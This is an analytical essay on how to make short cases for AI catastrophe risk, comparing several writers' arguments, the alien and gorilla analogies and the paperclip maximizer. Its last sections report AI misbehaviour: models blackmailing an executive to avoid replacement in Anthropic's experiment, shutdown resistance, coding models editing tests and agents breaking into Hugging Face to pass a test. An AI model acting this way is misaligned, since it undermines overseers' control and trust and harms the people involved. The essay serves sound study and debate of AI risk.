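A speaker who takes no position on how things will go wrong can't easily say how to prevent it. Flint's essay illustrates this, because he argues separately that AI deserves attention, concern, intervention and action. To justify attention, he assumes only that powerful systems may soon work without humans inside them. He compares this to spotting an object in the solar system that moves like no known planet or comet, which would be worth investigating but not yet worrying. To justify concern, he adds his claim about history. To justify intervention, he adds that companies roll out AI about as fast as market incentives would lead them to, which suggests that nobody has chosen the pace for safety. For action, he argues only that it's very hard to show that *nothing* would help, which is true but won't satisfy a minister who wants to know what to do.

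Lovre's advice is even more general. Lovre says a civilization should respond sanely to surprises, understand its technology, and keep the peace and the rule of law, all of which would help just as much against a plague or a banking crisis. The only suggestion specific to AI, which Lovre calls very speculative, is that we may need many AIs wiser than current humans to guide us through the change. That is hard to reconcile with slowing down, because somebody would have to build those AIs.

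Reardon's short argument avoids the premise about goals only because it doesn't describe a disaster. When he describes how things might go wrong, he brings goals back. He argues that evolution followed a simple rule, that whatever persists persists, and produced selfishness, fear and distrust, which led to nuclear weapons. AI training is also a search for whatever fits an objective, so self-interest might emerge there too, perhaps suddenly, between one check by the developers and the next. Someone who watched all of evolution squeezed into a single lifetime, he writes, could miss everything from the savannah to the internet during a coffee break. The only remedy he offers is caution.

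Flint is a partial exception to the trade-off. He assumes about as little as Reardon but still reaches a definite conclusion, that humanity should be able to choose the pace of AI instead of leaving it to the market. He can do this because his added premise is about speed, which people could change. The usefulness of a short case depends less on the number of premises than on whether one of them identifies a cause that somebody can act on. A writer can find that premise by removing each one in turn and seeing which remedy stops making sense. Without the premise about speed, Flint's argument gives no reason to control the pace. If the spread of unguarded systems is removed from Nielsen's, alignment research looks helpful again.

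Nielsen thinks much of that research does harm. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, which helped start the race to build superintelligence. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defense. He also recommends approaches such as "differential technological development", which roughly means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones. But when he asks himself "what to do instead?", he answers, "I wish I knew."

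A forum reader of *ASI existential risk* who half agreed with Nielsen argued that you can see superintelligence is dangerous without knowing whether humans can control it, but you need to know that to decide what to do. The best plan is to coordinate development between companies and countries if humans can control it, and something like pausing development or trying to make the AI benevolent from the start if they can't. Nielsen could reply that the power would be dangerous either way, so defenses are worth building regardless. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a government should ban superintelligence or manage it.

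The Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes much more in *The Problem*, which says that research labs are building technology "likely to cause human extinction" and calls for an aggressive policy response. The demand is clear, but a listener who doubts any of the premises has a reason to refuse it.

Linch makes a moderate number of assumptions, but his remedies don't really follow from them. His conclusion lists regulation, public pressure, safety research and an international slowdown, but none of his four steps shows which would work best. He thinks safety research, some of which he has helped to fund, improves our chances a little, while Nielsen fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely. Two people could each be persuaded by one of these short arguments, agree that AI is dangerous, and then fund efforts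 that work against each other.

### Six faults, and the author who repeated them

Linch wrote his piece because he thought earlier introductions to AI risk had faults that could be fixed. He listed six:

- They include too many extraneous details.
- They use overly complex analogies.
- They answer objections from insider debates that the reader has never heard of.
- They talk about themselves, explaining for example how the author disagrees with Yudkowsky.
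- They sound like science fiction, which may once have been unavoidable but isn't in 2026.
- They rely on jargon.

He admits that he repeated some of these. He left in extraneous details because that's how he naturally writes and he couldn't make the piece entertaining without them. He sometimes argued with objections that nobody had raised, though he thinks an ideal essay would deal with them so subtly that readers wouldn't notice. He used some jargon, though less than many earlier writers. The piece came to about 2,500 words, not counting footnotes and captions, against a target of 1,000 to 1,200.

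Some of Linch's details were probably worth keeping. His list of things AI does better than people mentions weather forecasting in passing. Someone editing for length would have cut that first, but it struck a reader from Jamaica. Before Hurricane Melissa hit the island in 2025, the standard forecasts had it just missing land, and the reader recalled that a Google model had correctly predicted the turn.

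Linch also wrote that in 2022 the median AI researcher did not expect AI to write simple Python functions until 2027. A reader asked for the source and pointed out that GitHub Copilot, released in October 2021, could already do it. Linch cited a chart from a survey and said he had left it out because describing it would take more than a sentence. A sceptic may stop reading at a surprising number with no source, so it would have been better to drop the claim.

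Another reader asked whether the piece should add that a few people controlling obedient superhuman AI might also be bad for everyone else. Linch decided that most readers already suspect that tech executives with absolute control over such technology won't be good for them. He also worried that a villainous chief executive would distract readers from everything else. A different reader proposed a much shorter story in which someone asks a coding agent for a virus that could kill almost everyone, and the agent finds a way to make one. Linch conceded that, depending on what you already believe, a case like Reardon's is in an important sense simpler. He hoped somebody would rewrite Reardon's without the jargon and tacit assumptions. But a reader of *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, a forum repost of Linch's piece, called it the best simple case they had read so far.

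### Matching the argument to the listener

Linch left out the executives because his readers already distrusted them. Each of the five cases suits a listener with different doubts, so the same thinking helps in choosing between them.

- For someone who worries about nuclear weapons but finds AI silly, Reardon's opening is hard to beat: "Human intelligence gave us the bomb, and companies are building a great deal more intelligence."
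- For someone who is sure machines will never want anything, Nielsen's case avoids the argument altogether: "Companies are building machines that could teach anyone to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards come off."
- For someone who thinks in terms of institutions and history, try Flint's: "AI is about to make people much more powerful very quickly, and nobody is choosing the pace."
- For someone who expects enormous change and assumes that it will all be good, Lovre's is enough: "Nobody has ever steered a change this big and this fast."
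- For someone who follows the technology but pictures a better chatbot, Linch's factory does the most work: "Companies want AI that runs the factory, and they can't check what it's really after."

(A listener who distrusts any talk of technology may do better with the blogger dynomight's comparison to an alien arrival.)

These sentences make different arguments, so they aren't interchangeable. If you're worried that AI will take over, but you persuade someone with Nielsen's case because it's easier to accept, they may put all their effort into screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would be a sensible response to the argument you gave them. They may also feel tricked when they find out what you actually think.

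If the listener is likely to ask what you want them to do, it's easier to decide on your answer first and then choose an argument that supports it. Someone who wants governments to slow AI development needs a premise about speed, like Flint's. Someone who wants tighter control of laboratory equipment needs Nielsen's recipes for ruin. Someone who wants more money for alignment research needs Linch's claim that nobody can verify what these systems will do, plus a reason to think that research could change that.

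## Using the comparison with an alien arrival

Most people have never thought about how a company trains an AI, but nearly everyone has some idea how they would feel if aliens were on their way. Comparing AI to an alien arrival lets a speaker appeal to that feeling and skip the technical premises. Writers have used the comparison to make two different points, and a listener can easily accept one and reject the other. The first is that we should prepare for something we know is coming. The second is that great intelligence is worrying in itself.

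### The message from space

In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote an article for the British newspaper The Independent. They described AI that might out-invent human researchers and develop weapons we can't understand. They asked how we would answer a superior alien civilization that told us to expect it in a few decades. They wrote that we probably wouldn't say "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but that this was more or less how the world was treating AI.

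Russell turned this into an email exchange in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, the aliens write, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years", and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

Neither version gives any reason to think the aliens are hostile, and neither needs one, since you would prepare for a friendly visitor too. Both rely on the premise that when something this important is coming, you should use the notice you get. The conclusion in 2014 was correspondingly modest. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group mentioned in the article, quoted the article's complaint that small nonprofits were doing nearly all the serious research on the subject.

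The joke's out-of-office reply no longer fits, because governments now commission joint reports on AI risk and the leading companies employ alignment researchers. A speaker who uses the email today might change the reply to "We've set up a committee, and here's some fuel for your ship." The arrival date also needs changing. Thirty to fifty years from 2019 is 2049 to 2069, while Campanella (2024) cites a survey of nearly 3,000 AI experts whose combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of AI that beats humans at any cognitive task by 2047.

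The aliens have also announced that they are coming, which no superintelligence has done. The email therefore assumes that companies will succeed in building one, so it won't persuade someone who expects progress to stall.

### Thirty clever weaklings

The blogger dynomight uses an imagined alien arrival to argue that intelligence alone is reason to worry. In the October 2025 essay *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments*, thirty aliens are on their way to Earth by ship. They are weak and unarmed, their technology is no better than ours, they breed about as fast as humans, and no more ships will follow. But each of them has an IQ of 300. If these aliens worry you, dynomight argues, AI should too, because AI with an IQ of 300 might really arrive in the next few decades.

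The story leaves out almost everything that people usually argue about. The aliens have no superweapons and can't multiply overnight. The listener doesn't have to know what orthogonality or instrumental convergence means, or believe that one machine will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In a forum discussion of the essay, dynomight agreed that aliens who could reproduce quickly would be more worrying, but feared that including them would increase the "surface area of disagreement". Someone might object, for example, that AI needs too much computing power to multiply quickly. The aim was to find the scenario that is hardest to dispute, even if it isn't the most likely one.

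Some large assumptions remain, though. We take it for granted that the aliens have goals, because they fly a spaceship. They presumably know each other and can act together. Nobody on Earth raised them, invited them or can retrain them. So a listener who accepts the story also accepts several hidden premises without argument, including the one that most intelligent sceptics reject, that the machines will want things. The essay makes this premise explicit for AI, which it describes as something that "wants things and does stuff and has relationships and makes long-term plans". But someone who pictures a better ChatGPT will doubt exactly this description.

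dynomight's own conjecture is that people who truly accept that such an AI may appear are almost always at least somewhat worried, and that people who aren't worried almost always don't truly accept it. The word "truly" makes this hard to test, since you can always say that a calm person hasn't really taken the idea in. A reader in a Hacker News thread about the essay, which Frontpage reproduces, separated the chance of getting such an AI from the chance of trouble if we do, much as Baker did in the Eliot thread. The alien story is only about the second.

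The IQ figure also causes needless trouble. IQ ranks people against other people, and another reader pointed out that with the present population the scale only goes up to about 196. "Far cleverer than anyone alive" makes the same point without inviting an argument about tests.

### Readers who weren't worried

Several people in the thread accepted the alien premise but weren't alarmed by it. One didn't see why thirty slow-breeding aliens with no better technology than ours would be frightening, and wasn't worried about losing a job to them. Someone replied that a rich person might clone the aliens on an industrial scale, and the first reader agreed that this was scarier. Another imagined finding out ten years later that the aliens run Dell and are crushing its competitors with chips they designed.

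dynomight had made the aliens harmless so that nobody could dispute the set-up, and lost this reader because they were too harmless. There may be no version that avoids both problems. If the aliens multiply, sceptics say that AI can't do that, and if they don't, some listeners see no danger.

A few readers would more or less welcome the aliens. One, replying to dynomight, thought things would probably be fine for two hundred years, with the risk growing as the alien population approached about 100,000. The reader thought the aliens would probably help with more immediate dangers in the meantime, and that humans would eventually modify themselves and the aliens until the two were roughly equal. The reader also asked whether isolating itself from more intelligent life would make humanity any stronger.

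That's a reasonable reply to the story, but it depends on the aliens breeding slowly. If their numbers grew by 2 percent a year, thirty aliens would become about 1,600 after two centuries and would take about four hundred years to reach 100,000. The owner of an AI can make 100,000 copies as fast as they can find computers to run them on, so the reply doesn't carry over to AI.

Another reader in the Frontpage thread agreed that superintelligent aliens and superintelligent AI are about equally risky, but concluded that we should take neither seriously, because we can't prepare for something we know nothing about. This reader thought it would be different if we had a blueprint of the aliens' biology, or of a related species with an IQ of 50. But today's models might be the AI equivalent of that related species, and researchers can study them as much as they like, so the objection is weaker against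 AI than against aliens.

Others granted the risk and asked what to do about it. dynomight personally thinks the risk is large enough to justify spending a lot, but isn't sure on what, and says the minimal argument doesn't imply even that much. Anyone arguing for a policy has to compare its risks and benefits with those of the alternatives.

### Which feature causes the worry?

A good way to test an analogy is to change one feature of the familiar case at a time and see whether your reaction changes. If it does, that feature matters, and you can ask whether AI shares it.

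If the thirty aliens had an IQ of 100, most of the worry would disappear, so intelligence matters, as dynomight says. If they were instead thirty humans with an IQ of 300, some people would still be uneasy, but many universities would offer them jobs. If you would worry less about these humans than about the aliens, your worry came partly from not knowing what the aliens want, as well as from their intelligence. To apply this worry to AI, the speaker needs some reason to think that we won't know what AI wants either.

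Films have also led people to associate aliens with monsters and mass slaughter, and one reader complained that the comparison attaches these associations to something unrelated. The Portuguese version is a check on this too, because films haven't given the Portuguese those associations. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, recalls that Hawking warned in 2010 that a more advanced alien civilization would probably destroy us, four years before he warned about AI. The comparison came naturally to him, but it won't persuade a listener who expects advanced aliens to be wise and kind.

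The other half of the test is to look for different comparisons that fit equally well. In Nick Bostrom's fable, sparrows plan to raise an owl chick as their servant, which would probably end badly for them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* allows that humans and AI may turn out like the sparrows and the owl, but points out that many other pairs of species live in mutualism, where each provides something the other needs. You need facts about AI to judge which outcome is more likely, because the number of available comparisons doesn't tell you. Barnett and colleagues raise this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where they found lengthy parables and analogies in place of evidence.

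### How AI differs from aliens

*People make AI.* Unlike an alien arrival, AI depends on human decisions. Campanella concludes that since AI will be a product of human ingenuity, its future is in our hands. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it should lower the risk a good deal if people can agree on what to do. But the companies building AI are competing and have a financial reason to lobby for it to come sooner, which nobody would have with a spaceship.

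Aliens might share nothing with us, whereas a language model has learned from what people have written about kindness, boredom and fair play. One reader in the thread argued that training forces these models toward something like a human mind. That makes bizarre goals somewhat less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a system can understand what people value without caring about it. A system that knows us this well would also be better at deceiving us than newly arrived aliens would.

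*AI can be in many places at once.* A company can run thousands of copies of one model, while thirty aliens would remain thirty for a long time. This mostly raises the risk. One advantage is that developers can put the same system through the same situation a thousand times, which they couldn't do with an alien.

*People can open AI up and turn it off.* One reader in the Frontpage thread objected that people can easily shut down a program but not an alien. Another replied that OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot, but brought it back because so many users defended it. A third noted that players also got the makers of *World of Warcraft* to bring back an old version of the game, which nobody takes as evidence that the game was plotting. The chatbot didn't resist being retired, but customers kept it running, and they would try harder to do so if hospitals and power grids depended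 on it. AI itself depends on chip factories, electricity and cables all over the world, so a bad enough war would shut it down within months. Someone answered that most of humanity would probably be dead by then as well. Being able to turn AI off lowers the risk a lot while a system is in the laboratory, but less and less as people come to depend on it.

*Companies sell AI.* In the comparison, nobody owns the aliens. One reader thought a better story would have aliens with an IQ of 300 working for a particular government or terrorist group, and another preferred a billion immortal aliens of average intelligence who happily work as slaves. The first is a good comparison for misuse and the second for unemployment, but both dangers are different from loss of control. The 2014 article in The Independent had already made this distinction, saying that the effects of AI depend in the short term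 on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it. Selling AI gives companies a reason to make it behave well, because customers don't want products that harm them, but it also spreads AI widely before anyone knows how it will behave when it's more powerful.

A writer can add all of these differences to the story. Suppose a company is growing very clever aliens in a laboratory. It teaches them from human books and can put any of them to sleep, but it can't tell what they want. It plans to rent out copies to anyone who pays, and its rivals are doing the same. This version is less frightening than a spaceship in some ways and more frightening in others. It describes the situation much better, but it's too long to fit in a sentence.

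### Gorillas, chimpanzees and a reversed alien story

Other comparisons use animals that everyone knows exist. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes what he calls the *gorilla problem*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and if gorillas could talk, they would tell us they were unhappy about it. In *Domination*, Butterick uses this example to argue against the comforting idea that we will control AI because we made it.

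Gorillas are closer to the AI case than aliens are in one respect, because the more powerful species came from the weaker one. They also show that a species can lose control of its future without anybody hating it. Because gorillas still exist, the comparison supports the risk of disempowerment better than the risk of extinction. The main difference is that gorillas never designed or tested humans and never had the option of stopping, which is why Campanella thinks we can avoid their fate by regulating AI.

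The second species argument is a more general form of the alien comparison. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and "That's scary." He calls it the most succinct argument for AI risk and uses it when he has only two sentences to make the case. Sometimes he says instead that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He says the argument is "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an *intuition pump*, a story that helps people see why something might be true.

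Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, supplied the missing reasoning in 2020. As AI Impacts quotes him, he argued that if AIs become better than us at the tasks we use to keep control, and don't want to obey us, humanity might become only Earth's second most powerful "species". In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he says this requires much greater intelligence, long-term goals, and goals that are misaligned by default, which is close to Grace's list. So the word "species" in Carlsmith's two sentences stands for most of the long argument. Every species we know of looks after itself, and people who hear the word will assume that AI would too.

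Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* reverses the alien comparison, with humans in the role of the AI and aliens in the role of its makers. Humans receive a message from aliens, encoded in the brightness of the stars, and whole professions of physicists, statisticians and cryptographers work on it. They deduce the aliens' physics and technology and finally escape from what turns out to be a simulated universe. The story supports the premise that a clever enough mind can learn a great deal from very little evidence, and so may be hard to contain. On a forum page about an animated version, one reader called it a poor analogy for AI risk but a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why very superhuman AI would be dangerous if misaligned. The main difference between the story and the AI case is that the humans are an entire civilization working together, and a single AI system might be nothing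 like that.

### State the premise, then the difference

Each of these comparisons supports one premise fairly well and is misleading about several others. When you use one, it helps to state the premise it supports plainly and then name the most important way AI differs, because otherwise the listener probably will. Someone in the thread brought up the off switch almost at once, and the discussion turned to chatbots and video games.

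For the message from space, this might be: "If we heard that aliens were coming in twenty years, we would get ready. AI may not come that soon, but we are building it, so we can decide how fast it comes." Here the difference strengthens the case because it gives the listener something to do. For the thirty aliens, it might be: "You'd keep an eye on visitors far cleverer than us, even unarmed ones. AI isn't a visitor with its own plans, but companies are trying to build AI that makes plans and carries them out." For the gorillas, it might be: "Gorillas survive because humans let them. Unlike gorillas, we can still choose whether to create something more powerful than us."

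Sometimes the conclusion no longer seems to follow once you have said how AI differs from aliens. If a listener stops worrying when you mention that AI learns from human writing and that its makers can test it and turn it off, the comparison was only frightening them. You will need an argument about how those safeguards could fail, which the comparison doesn't provide.

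## Using the paperclip maximizer

Comparisons of AI to alien visitors mostly don't specify what the aliens want. The paperclip maximizer, probably the best-known thought experiment about AI, gives the machine a deliberately pointless goal.

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses the paperclip maximizer twice. He first uses it to warn readers not to expect humanlike motives from a machine. A superintelligence might be content to serve people, he writes, but it could also have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the essay, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the machine converts the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't say that anybody had asked for paperclips. He concludes that the safest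 course is to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect us from other dangers such as nanotechnology.

Most people repeat something closer to the version in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI that manages a factory gets the goal of maximizing paperclip production. He adds that limiting the number of paperclips might not help. A machine with the goal of making exactly one million can never be quite certain it has counted correctly, so it might go on building equipment to check.

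### What follows from wanting paperclips

The story illustrates two ideas from the long argument, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, which Bostrom (2012) later set out together in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. The subgoals predicted by instrumental convergence follow from that goal. Making paperclips takes metal and energy, so the machine has a reason to acquire both. It can't make paperclips while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. It would make fewer paperclips if someone gave it a better goal, so it has a reason to prevent that too.

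The same argument applies to goals other than making paperclips. The reference page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and reasoning, describes a machine that converts all the matter it can reach into computer processors to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

The same reasoning can also be reassuring. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, since someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you isn't your friend. A machine would resist changes to a good goal as strongly as to a bad one, so he thought the choice of the initial goal was very important.

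The story shows only that a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. To argue that one probably will, a speaker has to explain how it would get such a goal, and there are two quite different explanations.

### Squiggles

Sources disagree about who invented the paperclip maximizer. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) credits Bostrom. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on a mailing list for the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. In that version, the machine's goal is to enlarge its paperclip collection, and there is no factory. An older wording in the Alignment Forum's edit history credited conversations between the two men in about 2003.

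Yudkowsky has since said that many readers took the wrong lesson from it, thinking that someone had ordered the AI to make paperclips and that it had obeyed too literally. Researchers call this an *outer alignment* failure, in which people give the system the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant an *inner alignment* failure, in which people try to give the system one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to us, such as filling the universe with microscopic shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. That's why the page now calls them squiggles. The boat that circled for points is a small example of an outer failure, and the system that kept collecting shields is a small example of an inner one.

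One reader on LessWrong objected to the new name because the squiggle and the paperclip have different meanings and implications, which seems right. If the danger is that a machine takes an order too literally, you can reduce it by wording the order better, or by building a machine that asks what you meant. Better wording won't help if the danger is that training can leave a system with a goal nobody chose. A speaker has to decide which danger to argue for, because evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

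### Four misreadings

The short telling can be mistaken for a prediction of a disaster at a paperclip factory, because it names an everyday product and usually a factory. Chen's article opens with the idea that humanity could end because a superintelligence wanted more paper clips. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes a popular computer game in which the player begins by clicking a "Make Paperclip" button and ends by converting the universe into paperclips. But according to LessWrong, paperclips were a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the subject, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, stirs no emotion. "Nobody would build that" is therefore a poor objection to the squiggle version, in which nobody intends to build such a machine.

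One objection is that the machine is stupid. Salon's *Our Weird Robot Apocalypse* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, said that paperclip doom seemed "kind of dumb" and asked why such a brilliant machine would take us literally. People who hear that a machine was *told* to make paperclips will judge it as they would an employee, and an employee who destroyed the world to fill an order would be an idiot. But this comparison assumes that the machine was trying to please its employer. If it wants paperclips for their own sake, it is achieving its goal extremely well.

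Listeners imagine a malicious tyrant when speakers say that the machine "turns on us" or "takes over". In an interview on the website Afflictor, Bostrom says he has in mind a machine whose goal is indifferent to humans, not one that is hostile or evil or hates them. The writer Richard Hanania had pictured an AI working its way up through normal politics, which he thought would be very hard. In a follow-up, he quotes a reader who answered that a paperclip maximizer doesn't need to rule humans, only to remove them. That would take less political skill, but still a great deal of power.

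*The machine is really a corporation.* The best-known argument of this kind is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. He never mentions paperclips, and starts instead from Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries and which covers the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies are just as single-minded, because they grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and ignore the harm. He thinks people in Silicon Valley imagine superintelligence this way because they behave this way themselves.

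A story about maximizing a product's output will almost inevitably sound like a story about business. Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He accepts that companies and superintelligences might be alike, because both would pursue something other than the full range of what people value. But he says this resemblance is no evidence against either, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars is no reason to think that fusion power plants will never exist. He also points out that the worry came from Yudkowsky and from Bostrom in Oxford before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

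Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was only using AI to write about capitalism. That's mostly true, but Chiang also says that the doomsayers' fears needn't reflect a real threat. His one direct reason is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that you could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems too abstract for us to follow. A commenter replied that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, you'd need to explain why most of them would be safe to live with. Another said that a powerful enough theorem-prover would want the atoms in his body for extra brainpower.

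Chiang could be wrong about AI and still be right to worry about the power of large companies, and someone can worry about both companies and AI. If a listener says corporations already behave like the paperclip machine, it's better to agree and then ask how a corporation would behave with no people inside it to object.

### Knowing and caring

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a stronger version of the complaint about stupidity. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him saying that a system that pursued one goal, such as making paperclips, while oblivious to all others, such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". He adds that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a thing and put it in charge.

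You can define intelligence to include having sensible aims, in which case the paperclip machine isn't intelligent. But it would still be dangerous, because it would be extremely good at achieving its goal.

One objection is that a clever machine would know that we didn't want this. Bostrom's 2014 book addresses it in discussing *perverse instantiation*, his term for a machine satisfying its goal in a way that its makers didn't foresee and wouldn't want. IEET, the website of a technology-ethics institute, retells one of his examples, in which programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile and it paralyzes everyone's face into a permanent grin. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, the machine knows what the programmers meant. But its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers meant.

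People often know what someone else wants without caring about it. A telemarketer knows that you don't want the call. Slate Star Codex gives the example of Facebook, whose employees all know that users value time with their friends offline, but which has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

This answers the objection that "it would be too clever to make that mistake", but not Pinker's other point, that nobody would put such a machine in charge. Pinker (2019), in *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now*, notes that Stuart Russell, who worries about badly designed AI, also lists five ways to manage the risk. To Pinker these look like reasons why the fears were misconceived. But having ways to manage a risk doesn't show that it was silly to worry about it. The methods help only if they work and people use them, and the long argument is about what happens by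 default otherwise.

Bostrom himself proposed one such method in 2003. People could ask the superintelligence to work out what they intended instead of spelling out a goal in full. This would remove much of the danger of a badly worded order, provided the machine already has the goal of helping them.

People who retell the story also usually leave out a limitation in Bostrom's essay. His argument that a machine would protect its goal applies to a machine with a definite, explicit top goal. He says it needn't apply to humans, whose drives compete and who may have no top goal. He recommended building machines with an explicit one so that a friendly machine would stay friendly. Today's language models get their behavior from training, and no part of the program states what they are for. So a speaker can't assume that a descendant of these models would pursue a single goal as relentlessly as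 the paperclip machine does.

### Chatbots that do what you meant

Hundreds of millions of people have now used a machine that understands ordinary requests, which hardly anybody had done when Bostrom wrote. The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a point close to Grace's about faces in a conversation summarized in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Machine learning already produces behavior too subtle for anyone to specify, such as flying helicopters, so he asked why human preferences should be different.

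Matthew Barnett, later one of the three writers from Mechanize, took this further after the release of GPT-4. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that people at MIRI should now think alignment somewhat easier than they used to. MIRI had said it would be hard to get human values into a form that a developer can consult and, in principle, set a machine to pursue. Barnett thinks this step has become much easier, because GPT-4 can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person can. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cares about them. Many readers misunderstood him, which he later blamed partly on his own careless wording.

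Barnett quotes a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at that sort of task.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always meant getting complicated values into a machine's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions was the easy part. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Bensinger asked what developers had gained, since a machine could already have asked a human what was good. Someone answered that a human adviser would be too slow and would lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected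 AI to handle language so well so early.

Another participant asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only *predicts* what people want. If a model reliably does what you intended, that is some evidence about its goals. It's weaker evidence about the goals of a much more powerful successor, which might face untested situations and have far more to gain by behaving differently.

Barnett is right about the version in which someone orders an AI to make paperclips. A chatbot asked how to make as many paperclips as possible will talk about wire and machinery, so if you tell the story as a warning about literal-minded machines, your listener can refute it with their phone. His objection doesn't apply to the squiggle version, which is about the goals a system acquires in training and doesn't depend on the system misunderstanding anyone.

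Newer models have also brought back part of the old worry in a different form. They sometimes follow the letter of a task but not its intent, as when a coding model edits a failing test to make it pass, or when the agents in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face to pass a test. These systems seem to understand their instructions, but training has rewarded them for the score, so they pursue the score. In this they are more like the circling boat than Mickey's broom. This is a small case of knowing what people want without caring about it, but taking a shortcut on one task is still far from having a single lasting goal.

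### When to tell it

The paperclip maximizer works well on someone who believes that a very intelligent machine would automatically be wise or kind, or that a machine would have to hate us to be dangerous. These are claims about what must be true, so one imaginary counterexample is enough to challenge them. It works badly on someone who asks how likely a disaster is, because an imaginary machine doesn't show that. It's also a poor choice for someone who already finds the subject silly.

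Here is a version that should prevent most of the misreadings:

"Suppose a company trains an AI to be useful, and the training accidentally leaves it caring only about tiny paperclip shapes, even though it understands what people wanted. Even without hating us, it would have a use for the metal and energy we depend on, and it would try to stop anyone from changing its goal."

The phrase "nothing but" is the most open to attack. Training might well give a system a mixture of drives, some close to ours, and a listener who points this out is disputing the most important premise. The speaker can answer that a mixture could still leave out most of what we care about, but will then need evidence about how real systems turn out.

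## Using misbehavior by present AI models as evidence

There is now plenty of evidence about how real AI systems turn out. Many recent short versions of the argument start from news stories instead of thought experiments about aliens and paperclips: "AI models already lie, resist shutdown and break out of their tests, so imagine what stronger ones will do." The listener can look the stories up and doesn't have to accept any philosophy.

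Using misbehavior by present AI models as evidence that future ones could cause a catastrophe assumes that whatever causes the misbehavior will still be there in stronger models, and will do more damage as they become more capable. Causes don't always last like that. Many toddlers bite, but adults hardly ever do, despite their much stronger jaws, because they have learned to say what they want. Toddlers also grab other children's toys, though, and wanting other people's things can last a lifetime. You can't tell from a single incident which kind of cause is behind it.

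*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Some of today's leading systems resist shutdown in some situations.
- Without substantial intervention, some future systems will too.
- Without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist shutdown when doing so leads to existential catastrophe.

Experiments can support the first claim directly. The second follows if the cause of the misbehavior persists. The third also requires a system that is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and that keeps resisting even when doing so would cause one.

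### The executive's affair

The best-known experiment is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. The researchers had 16 models from several developers each play Alex, an email agent at an invented company. In the main version, they told Alex to serve American interests. Alex then read emails showing that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle was about to replace Alex with a system that shared the company's new direction, and that Kyle was having an affair.

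The researchers ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 runs, and GPT-4.1 did in 80. Twelve of the 16 models used it more than half the time, while Llama 4 Maverick never did. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model used blackmail. Directly instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its rate from 96 to 37 percent.

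These numbers come from a scenario that the team rewrote repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more, so they don't estimate how often models blackmail people. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to reason with Kyle and that the rest of the board was out of reach, which made blackmail look like the only option left. Anthropic adds that putting so much relevant information together may have suggested to the models that they were meant to use it. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use, and it says the models generally preferred ethical options when they had any.

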